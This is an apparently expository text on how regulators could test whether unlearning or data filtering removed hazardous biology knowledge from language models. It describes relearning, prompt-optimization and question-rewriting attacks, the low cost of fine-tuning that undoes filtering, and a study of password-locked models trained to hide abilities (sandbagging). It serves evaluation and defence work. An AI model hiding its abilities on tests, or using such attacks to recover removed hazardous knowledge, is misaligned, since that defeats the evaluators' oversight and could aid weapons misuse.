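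Under Xiao and colleagues' formula, a direction that has recovered 5 per cent after 100 steps will have recovered about 40 per cent after 1,000, so a tester who stops at 100 could report a score comfortably below the limit. If accuracy is still climbing when the test ends, the tester should keep measuring, as EPA recommends for a well with rising concentrations. Because accuracy can also peak and fall again, the regulator should judge the model on the highest score that any attack reached.

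## How a test can give the wrong answer

Judging a model by the highest score any attack reaches is fair only if attacks bring out knowledge the model already had. If an attack supplies the knowledge, the tester may raise a false alarm and reject a model from which the developer had removed everything. A test can also give false reassurance by missing knowledge that remains, which can lead to a false release. Asking more questions corrects neither mistake, because both come from the test method rather than from chance in which questions were sampled.

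### Attacks that may teach

Feng and colleagues argue that some well-known attacks give the model the knowledge they are supposed to detect, which they call information injection. Their main example comes from Łucki and colleagues, who used a program to search for a 100-token string that would make an unlearned model more likely to answer correctly when placed before a question. The search used fewer than ten questions, yet with the string the model got nearly 55 per cent of the WMDP biology test right.

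Feng and colleagues compared the information such a string can hold with the information in the answers. The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens and each answer is one of four letters, so the two amounts are

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1{,}300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 = 1{,}430 \text{ bits}$$

The string could have encoded every answer it seemed to recover. If anything, the second figure is too high, because it includes answers that a model would get right by guessing. By Fano's inequality, 55 per cent accuracy needs only about 380 bits.

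The answers to ten four-option questions amount to at most 20 bits, so the string had room for them, but it may not have contained them. The search also used the activations of the original model, which still had the knowledge. More information could have leaked that way, but the calculation can't be used to determine how much did.

Feng and colleagues therefore trained a copy of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorized them, and used seven of the questions to optimize a string on that copy. They then gave the string to the ordinary model, which had undergone no unlearning and no training on the test. Its score rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent, or about 177 more correct answers. They conclude that an optimized prompt can inject knowledge. The string may instead have made a small model better at taking multiple-choice tests, or brought out biology that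 the model had learned but seldom used, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The rise occurred without any unlearning, but a tester who saw it in an unlearned model would probably have concluded that the unlearning had failed.

Fine-tuning can mislead in a similar way. Feng and colleagues took Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, and trained it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about other invented authors improved significantly. Since knowing about one invented author doesn't help answer questions about another, the model had presumably learned something about how the questions were written.

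### Clues in the questions

WMDP's answer options contain many clues that help a model choose the right one without knowing the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study that trained models from scratch on text filtered to remove hazardous biology, found that always choosing the longest option scores 46 per cent on the biology questions. The researchers also showed three larger models the four options without the question, and the models scored between 50 and 55 per cent. All three were right on the same 405 questions, almost a third of the test, compared with about 20 if each had guessed at random.

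Questions written by a program can have cruder patterns. *RippleBench* (2025) has nearly 353,000 generated questions on topics at varying distances from the WMDP biology material, and the right answer is C 44.1 per cent of the time. A model that always answered C would score 19 points above chance without knowing any biology. *RippleBench* notes that the imbalance doesn't affect comparisons between an original and an unlearned model on the same questions. That argument is weaker for a relearning test, because the model may learn to favour C between the two measurements.

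*Deep Ignorance* shows how much the result depends on these clues. In the table, the second column leaves out the 405 questions that models could answer from the options alone. In the third, the model never sees the options together, and a program checks which of the four texts the model assigns the highest probability. All figures are percentages, and guessing scores 25 in every column.

| Model | All questions | Without the 405 | Options not listed |
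|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 64.6 | 46.3 |
| Trained on unfiltered text | 52.8 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Trained on strongly filtered text | 39.9 | 34.7 | about chance |

The model in the last row would fail the 30 per cent limit used in the earlier examples, even though its developers tried to filter out the hazardous material before training. The filter may have missed some documents, but a model can also answer some of the questions using ordinary biology. An unlearned model could therefore fail without having kept anything dangerous.

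Clues in the questions probably don't explain the main relearning results, though. In one result that Feng and colleagues quote, fine-tuning an RMU model on five examples from the retain set raised its biology score from 29.9 to 62.4 per cent, compared with 64.4 for the original model. The new score is well above what the three larger models scored from the options alone, and five harmless examples can't have taught the model hundreds of answers. Deeb and Roger's historical dates also offer fewer verbal clues, and most of that knowledge came back too. Clues are a more plausible explanation for the results of attacks that optimize directly on the test questions, and for moderate rises to 40 or 50 per cent.

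### Picking a letter and writing an answer

A tester can score a four-option question by checking which letter the model gives the highest probability, or by reading the answer it writes. With the 100-token string in place, the unlearned model scored 53.9 per cent when it picked a letter and 26.3 per cent when it had to write the answer. Fine-tuning attacks showed a similar gap, particularly on NPO models. Feng and colleagues conclude that the attack may overstate what the model knows by improving multiple-choice accuracy alone. The written-answer score seems more relevant to misuse, because someone seeking help with a weapon usually can't give the model four answers to choose from.

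Format can even change which unlearning method looks better. Feng and colleagues searched for short additions to a prompt that would make Zephyr-7B answer correctly, and compared the original model with its RMU and NPO versions on 100 biology questions. The result depended on what the model had to do:

- When it had only to prefer the right letter to the other three, both unlearned versions did slightly worse than the original.
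- When the right letter had to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary, both did much worse.
- When the model had to write out the answer, RMU again lowered the success rate, but NPO raised it above the original model's.

A developer who used NPO could report a clear success by choosing the second format, and a critic could report a complete failure by choosing the third.

Reading a model's explanations takes longer than scoring its answers, but it suggests that scores exaggerate recovery. In one small exercise, a reader examined the explanations that two unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B gave after an attack on their activations had changed their answers. Only 40 per cent of the recovered answers looked genuine for one model and 47 per cent for the other. In the rest, the reasoning contradicted the chosen answer, failed to support it or made no sense. But unlearned models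 often write badly anyway, and even among answers that had been right all along, only 60 to 63 per cent looked genuine. Adjusting for that baseline reduces the attack's apparent success by between a fifth and a little over a third, compared with more than half without the adjustment.

### A budget for injected information

Feng and colleagues propose that evaluators set and disclose an injection budget, a fixed limit on how much information an attack may add to the model. They also want results for every unlearned model across several answer formats, so that nobody can choose the most convenient one. Finally, they suggest using memorization tests only as evidence that a passage remains in the model. If a short prompt makes a model reproduce a much longer passage, the passage is very likely still in the weights, but failing to find such a prompt proves little.

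For a prompt, the budget is easy to calculate, at about 15 bits per token with a vocabulary of 32,000. Fine-tuning is harder to account for. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a possible measure:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right)$$

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on training example *i* just before it learns from that example, and *L*_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples of the same kind. The sum estimates how many bits of generally useful information the model learned from the data.

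Suppose a tester fine-tunes two models on 100 four-option questions. Both start at 2 bits of loss per question, the same as random guessing, and finish at 0.8. If the first model's loss falls steadily over the first ten questions and then stays level, it has absorbed about 6 bits. If the second model's loss falls steadily over all 100, it has absorbed about 60. Their scores before and after could be identical. But 6 bits can't hold the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions, so the first model must have already stored most of them or learned a general shortcut.

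The measure doesn't show which is the case. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model improves quickly at first when it learns a task's format, which is different from acquiring an ability, and that a single example can reveal a rule that covers many cases. Their paper gives proofs and toy examples but doesn't test the measure on unlearned models, so writing it into a regulation would be premature.

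A strict budget may also fail to distinguish teaching a model new knowledge from eliciting knowledge it already has. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half the performance gap between a model and its fully fine-tuned version. If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 of them hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as the 100-token string. An attack with that budget could either recover a great deal of real knowledge or inject hundreds of answers.

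Testers could instead examine the model's activations, which leaves the model unchanged. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) estimates remaining knowledge from a model's internal representations, and finds that models with higher estimates are consistently easier to attack. A high estimate could therefore be a quick warning sign. However, if some of those attacks succeeded by injecting information or exploiting clues, their agreement with the estimates is weaker evidence than it seems that the estimates measure remaining knowledge.

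### Low scores that mislead

Standard questions can make an unlearned model look much safer than it is. In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B on 100 WMDP biology questions. The models scored between 21 and 32 per cent on the original questions. A second language model then repeatedly rewrote each question, building on the most successful versions, and the scores rose to between 31 and 93 per cent. Relearning tests hadn't predicted these differences between models. Two of the models had similar ordinary scores and similar relearning curves, but the search succeeded on 60 per cent of the questions with one and 33 per cent with the other.

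Feng and colleagues' objection also applies here. The program rewriting the questions had the right answer, which a real attacker would not. It could try up to 4,220 versions of a question and counted a success if any one of them produced the right letter. A model that guessed at random each time would be right at least once in ten tries 94 per cent of the time. Real models' answers vary less than that, but repeated attempts can still raise scores. Without any feedback to refine the search, 1,000 attempts left one of the six models at 24 per cent but raised another from 32 to 66 per cent. Some of the winning versions also changed the meaning of the question. In one case, a question about whether a procedure could work became one about whether it always works.

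Results on TOFU are harder to dismiss because the models had to write their answers. Seven unlearned models revealed the hidden facts in at most 5 per cent of cases when asked normally, and in 8 to 60 per cent after the search. But one published sequence contains both kinds of error. The hidden fact was the city where an invented author grew up, and one of the intermediate prompts named it. Earlier in the sequence, the unlearned model had given the right city in reply to the ordinary question, but the grading model recorded no leak.

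A model may also score badly because it refuses to answer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the model's accuracy on one set of advanced biology questions as 37.9 per cent, or 39.8 per cent without the refusals. The gap would be far wider for a model trained to refuse most hazardous questions. Severe damage to a model can also lower its score. When a gradient-difference version of Llama 3 8B was trained further on school arithmetic, its WMDP biology score rose from 26.4 to 54.1 per cent, but its MMLU score rose from 24.9 to 54.7 per cent as well. The first biology score was not evidence of selective removal, because the model could hardly answer anything at that point.

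#### Facts and practical skill

An accurate measure of what a model knows may not show what it can help someone do. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, describes WMDP as a test of conceptual knowledge. The best open-weight models in its comparison score about 86 per cent on the biology questions. *Deep Ignorance* notes that WMDP's multiple-choice questions don't directly measure dangerous capability, which may also require interpreting images or using tools. Newer tests are harder but have the same limitation. The model Beam scored 48.5 per cent on a biology test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, where a score of 33 per cent is better than the median expert's on questions in their own field. The Beam report adds that the test measures how well a model answers questions, not whether it can plan or carry out experiments.

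The trials with novices described earlier suggested that a high score may overstate how much a model helps in the laboratory. For unlearning, the greater worry is that a low score may understate that help. A model that has lost a list of facts may still be able to find the mistake in a failed experiment, put the steps of a procedure in the right order, or explain a difficult paper.

*Deep Ignorance* tested the last of these with 1,000 biology questions, each written by a language model from the abstract of a paper. Models answered the questions both with and without the abstract. Filtered models did well when they had the abstract, so anyone who could find the right paper could make up for much of the missing knowledge. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text, made models fail even when the text they were given contained the answer. However, every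 defence failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the abstracts. A regulator who relied on WMDP alone would miss all of this, so regulators should also ask for open-book questions and realistic planning tasks.

A model may also perform below its ability on a test. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) showed that this is possible by training models to hide abilities until a prompt contained a password.

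### Blanks and spikes

Chemists who measure contamination have the same two worries and routinely check for both. One check is the field blank, a bottle of clean water that the sampler opens at the site, handles like the other samples and sends to the laboratory. If the laboratory finds solvent in it, the solvent may have come from the bottle, the truck or the sampler's gloves, so the other results from that trip are in doubt.

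A spiked sample checks for the opposite error, a reading that is too low. A chemist adds a known amount of the contaminant to part of a real water sample and measures it again. Suppose the sample first reads 1 microgram per litre, the chemist adds 5, and the new reading is 3. The method has detected only 2 of the added 5, so something in the water is interfering with it, and the original reading was probably too low.

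#### A blank for a model

The blank would be a model that never learned the hazardous material. The tester would attack it in the same way as the unlearned model, with the same prompts or fine-tuning data, number of attempts and grader. If the attack raised the unlearned model's score from 28 to 55 per cent and the blank's from 28 to 45, only the 10-point difference would be evidence of remaining knowledge. Neither Feng and colleagues' Llama experiment nor Rybak and colleagues' *REBEL* had such a blank. The ordinary Llama model had learned some biology, and *REBEL* tested only models that had once had the knowledge.

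A good blank takes substantial resources to build, but testers can run partial ones with very few. One is to show a model the options without the question, since any score above 25 per cent has to come from clues. Another is to fine-tune it on false information. *Deep Ignorance* tried this in order to reduce filtered models' knowledge even further. It used a language model to rewrite biology papers so that the advanced material was wrong, then trained the filtered models on the result, but their scores on hazardous biology often went up. The paper suggests that biology-like text may have made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions. A tester could use this effect by fine-tuning one copy of an unlearned model on genuine papers and another on falsified ones, and treating only the difference in their scores as a sign of returning or newly learned facts.

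The questions used to score an attack must also stay out of the data used to build it. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a set of tests for models that handle images as well as text, generally keeps the two separate, as Deeb and Roger did.

#### A spike for a model

A spiked model has to contain knowledge that the tester knows is there. If the tester trained a model on invented facts, unlearned them, and then couldn't find them with an attack, the tester couldn't tell whether the attack was weak or the unlearning had worked. With Hofstätter and colleagues' models, the tester can enter a password to prove the ability is still present, then measure how much of it an attack finds without the password. If a model scores 26 per cent when locked, 66 with the password and 58 under attack, the attack has found 32 of the 40 hidden percentage points, or 80 per cent.

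Hofstätter and colleagues found that many techniques could uncover hidden WMDP knowledge in ordinary password-locked models, especially when combined. Uncovering it was somewhat harder in models protected with circuit breaking. On open-ended programming problems, most techniques failed, and only fine-tuning and a method that trains the model not to refuse uncovered the circuit-broken models' abilities. A test that reliably finds multiple-choice knowledge may therefore miss a practical skill, which is another reason not to judge a model's skills by its WMDP score.

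*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to providing a full set of blanks and spikes. The researchers trained 30 small models on material that included a set of TOFU facts and 30 on similar material without them, then tested how well 12 common measures of remaining knowledge separated the two groups. They varied the wording and format in both groups so that familiarity with a style alone couldn't separate them. Each measure received a score, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance.

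The best measure scored 0.95. ROUGE, which counts the words that a model's answer shares with the correct one, scored 0.79. If a tester picked at random one model with the knowledge and one without it, ROUGE would rank the one without it as more knowledgeable about one time in five. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) repeated the comparison with 20 measures. The paper's own new measure ranked first, so an independent check would be useful.

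These experiments used models with about a billion parameters, to which researchers had added the facts by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger found that such facts can behave differently from knowledge acquired in the original training. Dorna and colleagues also tested whether their measures could distinguish models trained on a whole set of facts from models trained on none, which is much easier than detecting that one fact in twenty remains. Chemists often spike a sample near the concentration that matters for the decision. Similarly, if a regulator's limit is 5 per cent of the answers, at least some of the spiked models should have about 5 per cent hidden in them.

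Chemists also spike the actual sample where they can, because a test on spiked clean water wouldn't show whether something in the sample interferes with the method. For the same reason, a spiked model should be a copy of the one under review, treated with the developer's own unlearning method. This requires the developer's cooperation. A developer whose model has failed an attack will want a blank, since it may show that the attack was at fault. But a developer whose model has passed has no reason to check whether the attack could have detected anything, so the regulator would have to insist on the spike.

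## Comparison with a model that never learned the material

Concrete is slightly radioactive even without contamination, so the survey team at the cobalt factory compared its floor with that of a similar building next door. The comparison works only if the two buildings are alike in everything except the cobalt. The neighbouring building measured 287 counts a minute. If it had been a wooden shed measuring 100, the company would have been held responsible for the natural radioactivity of its concrete.

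For a model, the equivalent is the blank described earlier, a never-trained reference model that is comparable in everything except the hazardous material.

### What counts as a match

Researchers define exact unlearning by this comparison. Training involves chance, because the program starts from random weights and takes the text in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. The definition therefore compares all the models that each procedure might produce. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) writes it as

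$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta_u) = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_r)$$

where Θᵤ is the unlearned model, Θᵣ is a model retrained without the forget set, and 𝓛 here means a probability distribution, not a loss. Approximate unlearning relaxes the equality. One common version requires that, for every set *S* of possible models,

$$P(\Theta_u \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\Theta_r \in S) + \delta$$

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. With ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, no result could be more than about 10.5 per cent likelier under one procedure than under the other.

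A regulator can't check either definition directly, because the developer submits one unlearned model, not a distribution of models, and usually has no retrained model to compare it with. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* concludes that definitions of this kind are generally not auditable. Testers who can afford a reference model have to decide which of its behaviours to compare with the unlearned model's.

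### Equal scores from unequal models

In *From Dormant to Deleted* (NeurIPS 2025), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made the comparison with image classifiers small enough to retrain. They trained a network on 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, then tried to make it forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. A network retrained without those pictures still classified about half of them correctly, because it had learned from 4,500 other aeroplanes. Several unlearning methods reduced the original network's accuracy on the 500 pictures to roughly the same level, so by this measure the removal looked complete.

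They then fine-tuned the networks on the retain set, which included none of the 500 pictures. For many unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100 per cent. The retrained network stayed at about 50 per cent after fine-tuning on the same data, so the fine-tuning can't have taught the answers. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore ask that an unlearned model do no better on the forget set than a retrained model after the same attack.

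The unlearned and retrained networks behaved differently only with unusual pictures. They behaved alike with typical aeroplanes because the remaining pictures were enough to recognise the missing ones. A test of hazardous knowledge will also fail to show a difference if general biology is enough to answer its questions.

Models that seem to match can also respond differently when the input changes slightly. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2025) found that unlearned image classifiers may still recognise slightly altered versions of forgotten pictures when a retrained model does not. The paper calls this residual knowledge and shows that it is inevitable when the inputs have very many dimensions. Even a certificate that an unlearned model is statistically indistinguishable from a retrained one does not automatically cover inputs that an attacker has altered. The comparison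 has to include altered inputs and fine-tuning as well as the original questions.

### Training a model without the hazardous text

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* are the closest thing to a public reference for hazardous biology. The researchers prepared the training text in two stages:

1. **Keywords.** A language model extracted key terms from the 24,453 papers in the WMDP biology forget set. A program kept every document with fewer than two of these terms, which was 91.58 per cent of the main training text.
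2. **Classifier.** A small model, trained partly on documents that experts had labelled, read the flagged documents and decided which to remove.

The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the keywords had flagged. The weak filter used the classifier only in the last part of training, where it removed 4.96 per cent of documents instead of 9.36 per cent. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens and saw no loss of ability outside biology.

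For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, both alone and with latent adversarial training, which trains a model while disturbing its activations to provoke the unwanted answers. Before any fine-tuning, these defences did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the model never saw the answer options together. These scores could not be used to tell which models lacked the knowledge and which only suppressed it.

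Fine-tuning distinguished the filtered models from the circuit-broken ones. The attackers trained each model on 305 million tokens of the removed papers, in roughly 10,000 steps. *Deep Ignorance* reports substantial resistance from the filtered models throughout, whereas earlier defences added after training had failed within a few hundred steps at most. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was even more informative, because it quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. Like the retain set in the aeroplane experiment, Wikipedia contains little of the missing material, so if only the unlearned model's score rises, that is good evidence that the model still had the knowledge.

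In open-book tests, the filtered models could still use hazardous information in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* notes that this may add little danger when the model has to get that information from a search engine, because a person could use the same search engine. This ability could even be useful in a hosted model, since the company could connect the model to a database of sensitive papers for vetted users only.

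#### How clean the reference is

Filtering the training data can only approximate a model that never learned the material. If the filter misses a hazardous paper, the reference model learns some of that knowledge, and an unlearned model that kept the same knowledge would pass. If the filter also removes ordinary virology, an unlearned model that rightly kept it may look contaminated. *Deep Ignorance* deliberately designed its strong filter to err towards removing too much.

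Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured how classifier errors affect filtering. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens. When they flipped some of its decisions at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by removing more text, but this somewhat reduced the model's other abilities.

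Few regulators could ask a developer to train a second frontier model just for comparison. *Deep Ignorance* released both a filtered and an unfiltered model, so a cheaper option is to apply the developer's unlearning method to the unfiltered model and compare the result with the filtered one. This would test the method but not the developer's own model, and the finding might not carry over to a much larger model.

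### Filtering larger models

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The smaller models would have learned too little about weapons to measure, so Rathi and Radford removed medical content and tried to keep biology. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a history article with one paragraph on surgery could stay in the training text with a placeholder replacing its medical words.

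An unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the largest filtered model's training compute to predict medical text equally badly. When whole documents were filtered instead, the fraction was one-thirtieth. This gap in compute grew with model size, because unfiltered models improve at medicine faster than filtered ones as both get bigger. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing.

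The factor of 7,000 measures how much the filtered model failed to learn, not how much training it would take to teach it afterwards. To measure the latter, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers until the models predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. The model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model, but the one trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many as the RMU model.

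In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, with and without those from viruses. The models learn to fill in hidden parts of a sequence, and biologists use them to predict how a mutation will change a protein. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins, and this effect again grew with model size. It hardly affected their performance on other proteins.

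Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. Even for the largest protein model, this took only 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor and cost $47 to $79. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. A rough calculation is consistent with that estimate. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, the attack would take about 13 exaFLOPs (13 billion billion operations), compared with 14 to 24 for the largest protein model.

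These prices leave out the work of finding the data. That hardly matters for protein models, because viral protein sequences are mostly public, but it could matter a great deal for weapons knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* concedes that an attacker who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more for very little money, and suggests that good data may be the bottleneck. Nobody has measured how much expert effort it would take to assemble a useful data set, so it is hard to say how much protection this gives.

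### Suppression during training

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to increase the resistance gained from filtering by also using some of the removed text. They again targeted medicine, removing the most medical documents until they had cut 20 per cent of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining text, they inserted one step that raised the loss on the most medical of the removed documents. This backwards training wrecks a finished model when used alone, but here the ordinary steps in between seem to repair most of the damage to other abilities.

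They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The figures are in millions of tokens. Token filtering replaces document filtering in its column, while RMU and suppression are added to document filtering.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | RMU added after training | Suppression added during training |
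|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression multiplied the attacker's work by about 3 in the smallest model and 20 in the largest. It reduced general ability only slightly, though it lowered biology performance somewhat more than document filtering alone did. Glarou and Jaggi trained only one model of each kind at each size and used a gentler setting for the largest, so the exact trend is uncertain.

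The absolute token counts are tiny. At the speed Maiwald and colleagues assume, 2.09 million tokens would take a model of this size less than a minute on one H100. Every model in the table reached the level of the unfiltered model during the attack. On medical exam questions, the suppressed models kept an advantage over document filtering to the end, but token filtering had caught up by then.

A suppressed model also makes a poor reference, however well it resists. It was trained on the hazardous documents, though only to become worse at predicting them, so its weights depend on what those documents said. In Deeb and Roger's terms, someone might be able to tell from the weights which of two worlds the model came from. Glarou and Jaggi raise a related worry that, without filtering, a large model might learn the medical material from ordinary training and suppression might then hide it. A regulator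 should treat suppression as another remedy to test, and keep a model trained on filtered text alone as the reference.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Rathi and Radford report that larger models need less fine-tuning to relearn, as a proportion of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues report that larger models need more. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the amount of original training. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, so the same amount of fine-tuning was a smaller share of it, whereas Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on about 315 billion tokens.

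In *DETER*, relearning takes 0.39 million tokens for the smallest suppressed model and 2.09 million for the largest, a more than fivefold increase. But the original training grew about ninefold, so relearning as a share of it falls from about 0.017 to 0.010 per cent. Someone could therefore use the same experiment to argue either that resistance grows with model size or that it shrinks. The total computing is more useful than the share for estimating the resources an attacker would need.

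The denominator is only part of the explanation. With document filtering alone, the medical models needed slightly fewer tokens as they grew, but the protein model with 650 million parameters needed roughly two to four times as many as the one with 150 million. Maiwald and colleagues explain that larger protein models relearn faster but also have more to recover. They tested the largest protein model, with 3 billion parameters, at only four points during fine-tuning, so the number of tokens it needed could be anywhere from a quarter lower to about 40 per cent higher than for the 650-million-parameter model.

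Document filtering resisted hundreds of millions of tokens of fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* but only about 100,000 in *DETER*. The two papers measured recovery very differently. *Deep Ignorance* scored answers to questions about hazardous biology, while *DETER* counted the tokens a model needed to predict the text of medical papers as well as a model trained on general educational web pages. Fine-tuning on medical papers quickly teaches their vocabulary and style, which probably accounts for much of the improvement. A model can learn these long before it knows much medicine. *DETER*'s unfiltered models were also smaller and had far less training than those in *Deep Ignorance*, so there was less knowledge to recover.

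The same difference may explain why document filtering beat RMU by only 1.5 times in Rathi and Radford's test, while *Deep Ignorance* reports an advantage of more than ten times over defences added after training. *Deep Ignorance* also compared filtering with circuit breaking instead of RMU. A regulator shouldn't combine these ratios or apply them to other tests. Despite these differences, filtering before training consistently slows relearning more than unlearning afterwards does, but at the model sizes tested so far, a determined attacker with suitable data can still undo the effect of filtering with little compute.

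### What training records can prove

Tests cover only the attacks that someone has tried. If a regulator could establish that no hazardous text went into a model, the evidence would also cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, except where the model could work out the hazardous knowledge for itself. A developer could try to show that no such text was used by providing a training log that lists the data used at each step and includes copies of the weights saved during training. The regulator would rerun some of the steps and check that they lead from one saved copy to the next.

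Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that a dishonest developer might be able to fake such a log. In each step, the program averages the updates suggested by a batch of *b* examples:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\nabla L(w_t, x_i)$$

Different batches can have nearly the same average gradient. The developer could find a batch without the forbidden example that would have moved the weights almost identically, and record that batch in the training log instead. The weights would be the same as before, but the log would appear to prove that the model had never trained on the example.

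Large batches make this easier because their averages vary less. If updates from single examples have total variance σ², the chance that the average update from a batch of *b* examples lies more than ε from the overall mean is at most σ²/(*b*ε²). Thudi and colleagues got within about 10⁻⁶ of the original weights of a small network that recognises handwritten digits by picking the best of many random batches of 1,000 images. They conclude that neither the final weights nor the log can prove that an example was absent. A developer can prove only that it followed a particular procedure, and only if an outsider can check this.

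Later work makes forgery look harder. A rerun of training never matches the original exactly, because different processors add numbers in different orders and round them differently. To go undetected, a forgery's errors must be no larger than this noise. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the noise and found that the errors of existing forgeries are far larger, often by several orders of magnitude. A verifier who sets the tolerance no higher than the real noise would catch them. Suliman and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that a perfect forgery with valid data may be computationally infeasible even for simple models.

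*The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows theoretically that the set of data able to imitate a given update shrinks rapidly as the tolerance tightens. Rare forgeries could still be easy to find for someone who knows how to search for them. *zkUnlearner* (2025) includes defences against two known kinds of forgery and uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove, without revealing the data, that it carried out a computation. These proofs could help a company that doesn't want to show a regulator its training text.

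Hiding a whole subject is probably harder than hiding one image. If hazardous or related documents make up 8 per cent of the text, nearly every large batch contains some, and the developer would have to replace them throughout the log, so random checks would catch a forger quickly. If 1 per cent of steps were false and rerunning a false step always exposed it, checking 300 steps would catch at least one with 95 per cent probability. If the developer had used a few hazardous papers in only 50 of 150,000 steps, the regulator would need to check nearly 9,000 for the same probability.

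Even an honest log doesn't establish what the retained text contained, so the regulator would still have to search that text for hazardous material, using filters that make the errors described above. If a model was unlearned after training, the log proves that it was trained on the hazardous text. The log can also confirm that the developer ran RMU with certain settings, but whether RMU removes the knowledge has to be tested. Records are therefore most useful to a developer who filtered the data before training.

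### What a model can work out for itself

A capable model may work out things that nobody taught it, as Bogen and colleagues pointed out about toxic molecules. This is a serious objection to the whole comparison, because a model with a perfect training record could still be dangerous. Siddiqui and colleagues chose image classifiers partly to avoid this problem.

Models sometimes appear to infer filtered knowledge when they have actually learned it from examples the filter missed. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents. Better filtering could, in principle, remove such examples. But Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models may learn a dangerous ability from the few that remain, in which case the benefit of filtering would stop growing with model size and start to shrink.

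Inference itself is harder to prevent because it draws on material the developer wants to keep. Some of the best evidence comes from the protein study, in which Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest model trained without viral proteins, using only laboratory results for mutations in non-viral proteins. They then measured how well it ranked the effects of mutations in viral proteins, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 per cent of the gap to the unfiltered model.

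The unfiltered model, however, had not received this fine-tuning. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same data, it also improved and stayed 0.091 ahead. The original gap was about 0.116, so fine-tuning both models closed only about a fifth of it. General knowledge of proteins clearly helps with viral ones, but most of the advantage from training on viral proteins remained.

How much a model can infer about material it never saw seems to depend on the task. When the researchers removed only some viral families from the training data, the models became worse at filling in sequences from those families and hardly changed on the others. Predicting a family's sequences apparently requires having seen that family, while ranking mutations relies partly on rules that hold for all proteins. In weapons-related biology, recalling the name of a particular strain is more like predicting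 sequences, and finding the fault in a failed experiment is more like ranking mutations. Filtering and unlearning should therefore work better on isolated facts than on practical skill.

A model that never learned the material can still score above zero, and its score rises with better reasoning and anything else that helps it, such as a search tool or more time to think. The reference model has to match the unlearned model in all of these, or the tester will mistake a difference in general ability for leftover knowledge.

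The land comparison also fails here. A survey team subtracts the background because the company didn't put it there, but an attacker gains as much from an answer the model worked out as from one it remembered. Suppose the original model completes 80 per cent of a set of hazardous planning tasks, the unlearned model 46 and the reference model 45, and the regulator's limit is 30. The developer has removed nearly everything the hazardous text added, but the model is still over the limit. Further unlearning of the same text would achieve almost nothing, so the developer would have to remove some ordinary biology too or restrict who can use the model.

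A regulator would therefore need two limits. One would apply to the difference between the unlearned model's score and the reference model's, which shows whether the developer's claim of removal is true. The other would apply to the unlearned model's total score, which is the better guide to whether the model is safe to release.

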